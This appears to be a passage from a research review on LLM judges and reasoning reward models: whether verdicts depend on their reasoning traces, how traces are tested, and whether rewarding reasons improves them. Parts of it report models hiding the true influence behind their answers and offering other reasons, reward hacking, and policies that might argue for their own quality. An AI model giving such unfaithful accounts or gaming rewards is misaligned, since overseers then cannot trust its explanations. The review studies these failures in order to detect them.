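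Studies disagree about whether detection or repair is the bottleneck. Polat and colleagues checked chemical claims against databases and gave the model the correct value whenever a check failed. Repair then succeeded 80% to 97% of the time, while detection ranged from 19% to 94% depending on the kind of claim. A second detector flagged doubtful formation energies without supplying the correct value. It raised detection of those errors from 19% to about 95%, but accuracy didn't improve. Only 46% of the flagged answers were correct on the next attempt, and many had been correct before they were flagged.

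In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) had LLaMA-2-7B, an old and weak model, retry the mathematics problems that a detector flagged. The retries used a diagnosis of the error type but not the correct answer. The model corrected 58 of the 473 flagged answers that were wrong, but changed 50 of the 67 that were right to wrong ones. The net gain was 8 answers out of 1,319, so repair was the limiting step here.

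The two experiments differ in their models and tasks, but both suggest that a critique is most useful when it includes the correction. For example, "the gap is 35 minutes" helps the reviser more than "the subtraction is wrong". This may also explain why the critics in *RefCritic* (2025) judged solutions fairly accurately but produced only marginal gains from refinement.

The reviser's own checking also matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) examined how models respond to pushback. When models had too little space to finish reasoning, giving in to bad objections and accepting good ones rose and fell together. With enough space, the two no longer moved together, and accepting good objections became the larger effect.

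### Flaws that a reader can't check

The argument from checkability works only if the reader can tell a real flaw from an invented one. That is easy for subtraction but harder for a claim about medicine or an unfamiliar recipe. Looking the claim up doesn't always help. In the work of Polat and colleagues, one check flagged 116 values as errors for band gap, a property that affects how a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The check compared them with a database of calculated values, which tend to be lower, so a reviser that relied on the check would have replaced right answers with worse ones.

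Some flaws are also hard to see without solving the problem. Hegde found that 67.1% of the wrong solutions contained no false equation. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model began by multiplying 16 by 3, which the problem never calls for, but did all the arithmetic correctly, so someone checking each line would find nothing wrong. To confirm a critique of the plan, the reader has to work out the right plan, which removes much of the advantage of checking over finding.

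A critique can also omit flaws, and a reader can check only the ones it mentions. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could name the flaw. They found no clear trend of this gap closing as models grew, which suggests that even large models leave out flaws they can detect. Faithfulness therefore matters for refinement too, because if a factual error led to the low score but the critique mentions only tone, the reviser may fix only the tone.

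### Improving an answer and auditing a reward model

An engineer auditing a reward model wants to know what produces its verdicts, and a list of real flaws in the answers doesn't establish that. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions. They treat auditing and debugging as different uses, for which faithful explanations may well help, and they accept that such explanations can also teach a person over time what an AI system is good at.

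*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, which is a suitable test for an audit. The trace about the train journey would fail this test if shortening the winning answer changed the verdict, even though a reviser could still use the trace's arithmetic.

Developers often use one model for both critiques and verdicts. Someone revising a single answer can check the critique and ignore what caused the verdict. But a developer who uses the same model's verdicts to select thousands of revisions for training needs to know the cause, because the policy will learn whatever those verdicts reward.

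## Does the verdict depend on the trace?

One way to find out what causes a reward model's verdicts is to change the trace, keep the two answers the same, and see whether the verdict changes. Cue experiments change the input instead. If the verdict stays the same however the trace is changed, the trace probably didn't produce it. If the verdict changes, something in the trace matters, but it may take more tests to find out whether the reasons given there made the difference.

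Researchers have cut traces short, inserted text into them, and replaced true reasoning with false. Others have examined judges' internal states for information missing from the verdict. Most of the experiments that alter a trace used problem-solvers (models that answer questions), and their results may not carry over to judges, which start with two finished answers in their prompts.

### Cutting the trace short

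Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested problem-solvers. They had a model write a full trace, then cut it off after the first token, the second token, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. If the model's eventual answer is already likely after a few tokens, the rest of the trace did little to produce it. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

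$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer given only the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and $p_T$ is its probability given all $T$ tokens. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are:

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

where $H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

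Suppose a judge writes a trace of four tokens. After each of the first three, the probability of its eventual verdict is 50%, and after the fourth it is 90%. JS(0.5, 0.9) is about 0.147, so CIR is 3 × 0.147 / 4 = 0.11. If the probability were 90% after every token, CIR would be 0.

A third judge might be at 50% after the first token and at 90% from the second onward. It scores only 0.147 / 4 = 0.04, although the second token settled its verdict. A low score therefore shows that most of the trace made no difference, but not that the model had chosen before it wrote anything. The scale also works differently for a choice between two answers, where a judge that stayed at 50% until the last token and then became certain would score no more than about 0.31.

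Yu and colleagues used outcome rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no earlier training of this kind, on 40 reasoning tasks. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. The correlation between changes in accuracy and changes in CIR was only 0.17, so greater accuracy did not reliably bring greater dependence on the trace. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out intermediate results, such as the equations of lines, and CIR rose. On a task of rearranging matrices, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to general plans. A judge could fail in the same way by listing criteria without checking the answers against them.

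A control experiment supports the low scores. The researchers trained the same model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where CIR was low and a reader could not recover the answer from the trace, the direct-answer model was about five percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. So on some tasks the model learned to write traces that it didn't need. This could also happen to the many reward models that learn from outcome rewards alone, but the experiment doesn't show how often it does.

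Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) provide the closest evidence on judges in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. They tested five open models with at most about eight billion parameters, with any special reasoning mode switched off. They obtained each verdict both by comparing the probabilities of the two verdict labels before the judge had written anything and by letting the judge write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if necessary, and taking the verdict from the text.

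The three Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict in both orders of the answers on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the setup, or 924 pairs in total. When the researchers forced an immediate verdict on these pairs, the judge chose the same position in both orders 89.7% of the time, almost always the first. When it wrote before giving a verdict, it chose the same position in both orders 47.5% of the time. On 420 pairs, swapping the answers changed the judge's preference under one method but not the other, which is possible only if at least one verdict differed between the methods. Writing therefore changed a verdict on at least 45% of the 924 pairs.

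That is good evidence that the verdict can depend on the text. But accuracy on these pairs was close to chance with both methods, so the text mostly reduced the preference for the first answer without helping the judge find the better one. When a judge opened with a verdict, its later text reached the opposite conclusion in 0% to 5.5% of the pairs checked. This agreement is weak evidence about whether reasoning affects the verdict, because these judges gave the verdict before the explanation.

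Comparisons of model sizes gave mixed results on whether a trace helps stronger judges less, but two further studies suggest that it sometimes does. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons when asked for only a verdict. On hard comparisons, weaker judges often got much worse, while a few strong ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), writing a critique first improved the accuracy of weaker models but did little for stronger ones.

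### Inserting text into the trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) added reasons rather than removing text, because removal can't show how a model would respond to a different reason. They asked three reasoning models, all acting as problem-solvers, for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions for which one item almost always appeared in the answer, such as Einstein in the list of scientists.

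They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's private reasoning, written as if it were the model's own thought, and let the model continue. The sentence was an instruction to leave out the expected item, with a reason. In the plausible version, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups misuse Einstein's name. In the extreme version, it was a hatred of humans. Finally, they asked the model why the item was missing. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

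| Model | Item listed, nothing inserted | Item listed, extreme / plausible reason | Influence disclosed, extreme / plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The question stayed the same, so the inserted text caused the change, but it is less clear that the reason in that text did. Each insertion also contained an instruction to avoid the item, and Qwen3-235B avoided it about equally often whether the reason was absurd or sensible. Inserting the instruction without a reason would show whether the reason had any additional effect. For a reward model, the comparable test would insert a claim about one of the answers, such as "B miscalculates the interval", without naming a winner.

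Models that didn't disclose the inserted reason gave other reasons. One said that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. But the disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but they count 30,000 follow-ups, one for every answer with inserted text. With plausible reasons, 43.6% of DeepSeek-R1's answers still included the item, so there was no omission to explain. Among the answers that left it out, the disclosure rate could be as high as 63%. Even with that correction, the rates for extreme reasons remain very low for all three models.

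For someone auditing a reward model, this is another reason to rely on the original trace more than on an explanation requested later.

### Replacing true reasons with false ones

A replacement test changes one step of a trace and leaves everything else in place. *LIFT* (2025), which studies problem-solvers, measures the effect of changing step $r_i$ as

$$\log p(a \mid q, \mathbf{r}) - \log p(a \mid q, \mathbf{r}^{(i)})$$

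where $q$ is the question, $a$ the original answer, $\mathbf{r}$ the original trace and $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ the trace with the changed step. The more the step mattered, the larger the result.

In the train journey example, suppose the probability of verdict A is 95%. A researcher changes "B subtracts 25 minutes instead of 35" to "B correctly subtracts 25 minutes", and the probability falls to 38%. With natural logarithms, the effect is log(0.95 / 0.38), or about 0.92. If changing a remark about B's tone lowers the probability only to 93%, the effect is about 0.02. The judge's verdict evidently depends far more on the remark about subtraction than on the one about tone.

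Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, replaced the whole rationale. Their model is the closest in this literature to a trained pairwise reward model. In training, they showed Qwen3-8B two possible next actions in a simulated household task, one from an expert's record and one sampled from the model. The model reasoned about them and picked one. The reward depended on the choice and its format, not on the reasoning. This training was meant to prepare the model to act on its own later, so it never served as a reward model.

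The researchers tested the model on 400 new pairs before and after this training. The model either reasoned freely, chose without a rationale, or received a plausible but false rationale in place of its own and could add only its choice.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, own rationale | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct, no rationale | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct, false rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
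| Chose the action the false rationale favored | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Before training, the model followed the inserted false rationale 81.75% of the time, but writing its own rationale did not improve its accuracy. A model can therefore be easily swayed by inserted text and still not benefit from its own reasoning. After training, writing its own rationale raised accuracy by 5.75 percentage points, or 23 of 400 pairs. Most of the improvement from training came from choosing better without any rationale.

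The fall from 81.75% to 28.25% is good for robustness. A policy in training might learn to fill its answers with arguments for its own quality, and a reward model that repeats such an argument in its trace should still be able to reject it. With the false rationale in place, the trained model chose correctly about half the time. (Another 21% of its outputs apparently named neither action.)

The same result makes it harder to treat the trace as an explanation of the choice. The model had no room to write a correction, so whenever it chose correctly, it picked the action that the visible reasoning had not supported. Something outside the rationale must have determined the choice. The model can presumably still choose independently of the text when it writes its own rationale. But in normal use the rationale and the choice usually agree, so a reader can't tell which choices depended on the text.

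*RFEval* (2026) defines faithfulness by two separate conditions. The model's reasoning and answer to a question must take the same side, both with and without inserted counterarguments, and inserting the counterarguments must change the position of either the reasoning or the answer. The correct choices made despite a false rationale fail the first condition. But the model might never have written those false rationales itself, and ignoring an unfamiliar argument doesn't prove that it ignores its own.

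Replacement tests can also exaggerate how much the reasons matter. If the inserted text ends with "so action 2 is better", the model may just copy that conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a judge that reasons first has already written its choice before it reaches the verdict, so the verdict token only repeats it. A fair test has to remove any sentence that names the winner.

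*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) changed the verdict instead. It studied how LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill in text in any order, checks factual claims. The researchers fixed an incorrect verdict and had LLaDA write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the fixed verdict and supported the correct one. LLaDA normally settled on a verdict within its first few steps, but when the researchers varied the quality of the justification, the verdict still depended strongly on it. Settling on a verdict early therefore doesn't prove that later reasoning is irrelevant. Ordinary judges write from left to right, so they may behave differently.

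### Looking inside the judge

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If a probe can predict which answer people prefer, the activations contain information about that preference, but the judge may not use it to reach its verdict. Researchers can show that the activations influence the verdict by editing them, but this doesn't establish that the judge normally relies on the information the probe found.

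*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studies 64 open-weight models and 14 datasets. On a set of pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface, the verdicts of 50 judges, averaged over both answer orders, agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. Probes trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Length explains some of the difference, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other measured surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

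Across eight benchmarks, probes beat the raw verdicts by an average of 11.7 points, and the advantage was largest where surface features were most misleading. But on two of the benchmarks, the probes did slightly worse than verdicts averaged over both orders.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened in 41 judges by copying activations from one run of a judge into another. At the median, copying first changed the verdict 58% of the way through the network's layers, while a standard method of reading the verdict from the layers could read it only from 91%. Removing the direction in the activations that carried length bias eliminated the bias but didn't improve the judges' agreement with people. How early copying could change a judge's verdict was also unrelated to how much a probe improved on that verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judges use the preference information that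 the probes find.

These layers are stages in processing a single token, so a verdict that forms in the middle layers has not necessarily formed before the trace. The researchers took verdicts directly from the output probabilities and did not compare the probes with a judge that reasons at length first. A written trace might bring out some of the hidden preference information. The study shows that a verdict can summarize poorly what a judge has computed, but it doesn't test whether a trace summarizes it better.

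Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, used probes to predict whether a judge would change its preference if the two answers were swapped. Four small judges wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score and a verdict for 534 pairs of answers. The probes used activations recorded just before the verdict, from one order only. Their AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen pair that flips above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored 0.06 to 0.11 higher than a predictor based on the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of the two verdicts, the lengths of the answers and the judge's choice. Without retraining, they scored between 0.69 and 0.85 on a second benchmark.

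The judge's internal state therefore contains information about a weakness that its stated confidence only partly reflects. But the probe read that state after the judge had written its reasoning, so the result can't show that the judge had decided beforehand. The researchers also didn't test whether someone could predict the flips from the text of the reasoning. They claim only that activations predict flips, not that the judge uses this information.

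Probes placed before the trace and at intervals through it would provide more relevant evidence. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses probes this way to find when a model's decision to intervene becomes predictable during its reasoning. But an accurate prediction from the first token might reflect how obvious the right choice was rather than a decision the model had already made.

### Steps that look important and steps that are

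Even if a verdict depends on the trace, a reader has to know which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for problem-solvers, mainly small Qwen3 models working on mathematics. They split each solution into steps and had the same model continue from each point 50 times. If $v_t$ is the share of continuations from just before step $t$ that reach the original final answer, the importance of the step is

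$$A_t = v_{t+1} - v_t$$

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from 52% to 94%. Both steps read like ordinary self-checking. The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test set were consequential.

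They then asked other language models, acting as judges of the solutions, to identify the consequential steps from the text. They scored each judge on how well it ranked those steps at the top, where random ranking would score about 0.02. A perfect score of 1 was not achievable because the importance values were estimates, so the researchers set a ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict labels derived from the other half. The best prompted judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored one ninth of that ceiling.

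Models fine-tuned for the task did better, but mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where they scored 0.28 to 0.30 against a ceiling of about 0.6. On correct solutions they scored at most 0.10, against a ceiling of at least 0.51. When they flagged only the top 0.5% of steps, 55% to 60% of the flags were accurate in wrong solutions and 8% to 16% in correct ones. Wrong solutions may be easier because the consequential step is often the one where the answer suddenly appears.

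The study didn't test human readers or the traces of reward models. If reward models are similar to the models it tested, a developer who asks another model to pick out the reason that decided a verdict will often get the wrong one.

The measure also treats a step as unimportant if the model would have reached the same verdict anyway. Suppose a judge calculates the length of the train journey correctly every time it considers the pair. Every continuation from the start of the trace then leads to verdict A, so the calculation gets an importance of zero, even though the judge might choose B if it had to answer without calculating. Du and colleagues acknowledge this difference between a logically necessary step and one that changes the expected outcome.

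The same difference affects another of their findings. With thinking switched on, the share of solutions that were likely to be correct from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began. But each of the 50 continuations contains reasoning, so a high probability at the start shows that the model reliably gets the answer when it reasons. Only a truncation test can show whether it needs to reason.

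In one of their smaller experiments, which is closer to judging, Qwen3-1.7B read 100 accounts of personal conflicts and decided whether the author was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt included a cue that favored the author, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. The cue seems to have largely fixed the verdict in advance, so what the model wrote next rarely changed it.

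### An experiment on a trained reward model

None of these studies altered the trace of a reward model trained to reason before giving its verdict. Outside researchers have run RM-R1 and the larger model from *Reward Reasoning Model* in their own tests, so such an experiment is practical.

It would start with several thousand pairs and the traces that the reward model writes about them, with any sentence that names the winner removed. The model would then give a verdict after each of several versions of the trace. Filler text of the same length is an essential control, which *Why2Speak* also uses, because a model may benefit from having more tokens to compute with, whatever they contain. The two views predict different results:

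| Text before the verdict | If the stated reasons decide | If the trace only justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | Often the same verdict as with no trace | Original verdict |
| Main reason reversed | Verdict often changes | Original verdict |
| Minor remark reversed | Original verdict | Original verdict |
| The model's own trace for the opposite verdict | Verdict often changes | Original verdict |

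The last version avoids the problem of unfamiliar arguments because the reward model generates the traces itself. A model that judges a close pair of responses many times will sometimes reach different verdicts, and researchers could swap the traces from those runs without writing any false reasons themselves.

Researchers should also edit the answers while keeping the trace fixed. Suppose the trace says that answer B subtracts wrongly, and they correct the subtraction in B but leave that statement in place. If the model still prefers A, its verdict may depend on the trace, and if it switches to B, the answers are influencing the verdict directly. Correcting the trace as well would show whether the preference for A came from the outdated statement or from something else, such as A's length.

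Each version needs two runs, one in which the model must give its verdict at once and one in which it can keep writing. Only the second run can show whether the model notices a false reason and corrects it in writing, which is very different from silently ignoring it. The researchers should report results separately for pairs on which the model gives the same verdict without a trace. Those pairs are probably the majority, and a single average would hide any strong dependence on the trace in the rest. Running the same tests on the model before and after outcome-only training would show whether the training weakened the connection between trace and verdict.

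If reversing the main reason usually changed the verdict and reversing a minor remark didn't, researchers would have good reason to read that reward model's traces as explanations of its verdicts on similar pairs. They would still need cue experiments to find out what led the model to write those reasons.

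## Does training on reasons improve the trace and the reward model?

In 2026, five research groups trained reward models by rewarding their reasons as well as their verdicts. Their standard for a good reason came from human experts, a stronger model, or checks on whether the reasons are sound on their own. The resulting models generally give sounder reasons than models rewarded only for their verdicts, and their verdicts are often slightly more accurate. It is less clear whether their reasons are also more faithful, because none of the methods rewards a model for stating what actually determined its verdict.

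### Matching a list of human reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues, the Qwen team that proposed rationale consistency (the share of human reasons a judge recovers), turned a similar measure into a reward. The reward model writes a ranked list of reasons before its verdict, as in the benchmark, and another language model matches it with the experts' list. The reward model earns the list's average precision, a measure from research on search engines:

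$$AP = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{k} P_k\, h_k$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of human reasons, $h_k$ is 1 if the reason at rank $k$ matches one of them and 0 if it doesn't, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match.

Suppose the experts gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match. The share of reasons listed so far that match is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so the score is (1 + 0.667) / 4 = 0.417. Matches at ranks 1 and 2 would score 0.5, and matches at ranks 4 and 5 only about 0.16. The model therefore scores higher when it lists the experts' reasons earlier.

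The researchers multiply this score by 1 if the verdict is correct and by 0 if it is wrong, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong verdict. Multiplying also lets the model learn from easy pairs. When every verdict in a group is correct, outcome-only rewards are identical and give GRPO no training signal, but the multiplied rewards usually still differ because the reasons vary in quality.

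Like rationale consistency, average precision doesn't penalize invented faults if they come last. In the example, adding ten invented faults after rank 3 would leave the score at 0.417, and a chance match among them would raise it. The benchmark's limit of five reasons did not apply during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a reward based on recall, the share of the human points that a critique covers, tended to lead to reward hacking, so they chose a measure that also penalizes unmatched points.

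### Requiring the decisive reason

R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and a second model confirms that the explanation names the decisive difference between the answers, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro does this checking in their benchmark, but it would have cost too much to run on every training output, so they used the open model GPT-OSS-120B for training. Its decisions agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's at F1 scores of about 84% to 91%, depending on the benchmark.

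Most of the training pairs came with a label but no written reasons, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons for them, given the known winner, as it had for the benchmark. R-Align's reward model learns from Gemini 3 Pro's analysis of each pair, while the outcome-only control learns from the labels alone. Some of R-Align's advantage may come from this extra knowledge, as in distillation, rather than from checking reasons.

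### Extending a few human critiques to many pairs

RM-NLHF, which Wang, Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the critique shares enough of its core arguments with a human critique. A wrong verdict gets no reward, however good the critique. Human critiques are expensive and most preference data has none, so an auxiliary model predicts the bonus for pairs without one. The researchers keep updating this predictor on the pairs that have human critiques, because the reward model's writing changes during training and a fixed predictor becomes less accurate.

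They also tried a simpler scheme that gave the bonus only on pairs with human critiques and used outcome rewards for the rest. It did worse than outcome-only training on all the data, and they attribute this to conflicting reward signals.

*EnGRICH* (October 2026) extends human critiques in a more detailed form. For each pair, a rubric generator writes the points that a good critique should cover. A verifier then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique scores

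$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers three of six points, omits two and misstates one gets 6 / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.6. A misstated point adds twice as much to the denominator as an omitted one. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of $q$, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

The rubric also helps when every verdict in a group is wrong, which would normally teach the model nothing. The reward model is given one of its failed critiques with the rubric and the labels, but not the correct verdict, and tries again. If it now chooses correctly, the new attempt replaces the old one. However, the rubric may reveal the correct verdict through points such as "B subtracts 25 minutes instead of 35."

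The rubric generator learns first from 12,000 pairs with human critiques. On another 48,000 pairs, it gets a higher reward when its rubric scores critiques with correct verdicts above critiques with wrong ones. Here the verdicts are again the standard for judging reasons, so the generator would also be rewarded for a rubric that favored some incidental feature of correct critiques. Continued training on the human critiques pushes its rubrics toward human standards.

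### Checking reasons without a reference

In DeCert, the method in *Judging the Justification* (October 2026), the reward model writes observations about both answers under criteria such as correctness and completeness, names a winner or a tie for each criterion, and then gives a verdict. Other language models help score the result on three properties, without comparing the reasons with anyone else's.

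*Soundness* depends on whether the answers support each claim and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A claim can score no higher than the weakest claim it rests on, so a valid inference from an invented fact gets a low score.

*Coverage* measures whether the reasons address what matters. GPT-4o-mini reads the question and the answers, but not the judgment, and lists up to six issues with a weight for each. The score is the weighted share of these issues that well-supported claims address. The list is a weak point, because on 500 examples where people had also identified issues, GPT-4o-mini found only about 29% of theirs, and about 32% of the issues it listed matched one of theirs.

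*Decision support* depends on whether the stated comparisons are enough to secure the verdict. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$ and a comparison value between −1, which fully favors B, and 1, which fully favors A. The verified reasons narrow that value to an interval from $L_k$ to $U_k$. If they don't settle a criterion, it keeps the whole range from −1 to 1. For verdict A, the margin is the lowest total that the intervals allow, and the score rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

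$$\text{margin} = \sum_k w_k L_k \qquad \text{decision support} = \frac{1 + \text{margin}}{2}$$

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4. According to the reasons, correctness favors A by between 0.5 and 1, but they don't mention clarity. In the worst case, correctness favors A by only 0.5 and clarity fully favors B, so the margin is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1. The reasons therefore don't guarantee the verdict, and decision support is 0.45. If the model had stated that the answers were equally clear, the worst-case margin would be 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 and decision support would be 0.65.

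The formula thus treats the omission of a criterion as possible evidence against the verdict. But the reward model's instructions allow it to omit a criterion that doesn't distinguish between the answers, so it can lose points for a permitted omission.

The published scores also look higher than the formula would give. In the paper's example about the travel time of light, the judgment that called five minutes "factually correct" scored 0.232 for soundness, 0.5 for coverage and 1.0 for decision support. Decision support should probably have been lower if unsound claims had been removed before the worst case was calculated. The overall score, which is the geometric mean of the three, is 0.49 for this judgment and 0.98 for a better judgment of the same pair.

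To build training data, the researchers collected eight judgments of each pair, five from Qwen3-8B and three from GPT-4o. When some verdicts were right and others wrong, they trained the model to prefer the best judgment to the worst, ranking every correct verdict above every wrong one. When all eight were right, they paired the judgment with the best reasons against the one with the worst, as long as the gap was large enough. In these pairs, about 3,000 of the 8,000 used for training, both verdicts were correct, so the model could learn only from the difference in reasons.

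### Sounder reasons, slightly better verdicts

The table compares outcome-only training with two of the methods on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs of answers about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The first number in each cell is the outcome-only control's accuracy. For DeCert, a JudgeBench verdict counts only if it is correct with the answers in both orders, so the two methods' scores on that benchmark aren't comparable.

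| Method | Starting model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision × verdict | Qwen3-14B | 83.6 → 86.7 | 70.0 → 79.1 |
| Average precision × verdict | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 → 87.1 | 75.7 → 82.0 |
| DeCert | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 → 67.0 | 39.1 → 42.6 |
| DeCert | Qwen3-8B | 73.5 → 76.2 | 48.3 → 52.0 |

The reasons improved most on data similar to the training data. On HelpSteer3 pairs, Wang, Liu and colleagues' model reached a rationale consistency of 0.3718, compared with 0.2108 after outcome-only training. On creative-writing pairs, it reached 0.2526, compared with 0.1677. The untrained model had already scored 0.2385 on the creative-writing pairs, so outside the training domain the method mainly prevented the drop caused by outcome-only training. Some of the larger gain on HelpSteer3 may come from learning which faults the dataset's experts tend to mention.

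One-sided praise grew to 62% of the reasons under outcome-only training but almost disappeared, at 0.05%, under training on reasons. This is close to what the reward trains for, since a reason earns credit only if it matches a specific human point.

DeCert provides better evidence of transfer, because it improved on a measure that its training didn't use. The starting model's reasons had an average precision of 0.206 when scored against human lists. Training without the 3,000 pairs that differ only in their reasons raised this to 0.221, and training with them raised it to 0.262.

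DeCert's accuracy seems to depend heavily on details, though. With Llama-3.1-8B, outcome-only training got 46.7% of RM-Bench pairs right in both orders, and DeCert got 52.9%. Replacing DeCert's geometric mean with an ordinary average lowered its accuracy to 43.0%, below that of outcome-only training. Some of the gain may also come from extra data, since outcome-only training learns nothing from groups in which every verdict is correct.

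R-Align had a large effect on reasons and a small effect on verdicts. The first number in each cell is again for the outcome-only control. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that lack the decisive reason.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 73.1 | 44.6 → 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | RewardBench2 | 89.2 → 89.8 | 25.9 → 21.7 |
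| Qwen3-8B | PPE-Preference | 63.7 → 63.6 | 47.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 46.9 → 29.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | RewardBench2 | 88.1 → 92.0 | 29.0 → 14.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | PPE-Preference | 65.7 → 65.7 | 45.7 → 26.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the training and test references, so these results show that the model learned to give Gemini 3 Pro's reasons. On HelpSteer3, where the references draw on experts' comments, the results are also fair evidence that the model's reasons became sounder.

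In RM-NLHF, adding the reward for critiques raised the seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven benchmarks by 1.9 percentage points, from 61.6% to 63.4%. Wang, Wang and colleagues print an average of 64.8% with that reward, which would make the gain 3.2 points, but this figure matches the average of the first six benchmarks only.

*EnGRICH* compares several methods on the same starting models and seven benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, outcome-only training averaged 65.9%, the Qwen team's method 65.9%, RM-NLHF 66.3% and EnGRICH 69.2%. With Gemma3-12B, the figures were 67.4%, 66.6%, 67.2% and 70.3%, in the same order. EnGRICH's developers ran all of these tests, which is a reason for caution. The Qwen team's method could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while the other three used all 60,000, so roughly matching outcome-only training is a respectable result.

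The same experiments suggest that a few human critiques do little for accuracy unless developers can extend them to the rest of the data. When EnGRICH used its rubrics only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the Gemma model's average fell to 67.4%, the same as with outcome-only training. When the rubric generator stopped learning after its initial training, the average was 66.7%. The failure of RM-NLHF's simpler scheme also supports this conclusion.

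### Policies trained with the new reward models

The new reward models also did fairly well at training policies. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested their policies on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers. On creative writing, the policy scored 41.12 before reinforcement learning, 62.00 after training with the outcome-only reward model, and 69.08 after training with the new one. On hard prompts, the two trained policies scored 19.10 and 21.22, with overlapping confidence intervals. Those intervals cover uncertainty in the evaluation but not variation between training runs.

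The policy improved in creative writing even though its reward model's reasons in that domain were hardly better than the untrained model's. They were much better than the outcome-only model's, however, so the policy may have benefited mainly because its reward model avoided the decline in the quality of reasons that usually comes with outcome-only training.

In experiments by Lai and colleagues, the policy started with an average score of 53.9 over eight benchmarks. With the smaller reward model, the average rose to 59.7 under R-Align, compared with 57.6 under outcome-only training. With the larger one, it rose to 61.7, compared with 59.4. R-Align also better preserved the policy's math performance with the smaller reward model. The score on problems from a 2025 competition fell from 67.6 to 64.2, compared with 58.3 under outcome-only training. But the score on IFBench, a test of instruction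 following, fell from 32.0 to 26.9, compared with 30.3 under outcome-only training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues had four language models compare policies trained with and without their reward for critiques. The policy trained with that reward won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the wins.

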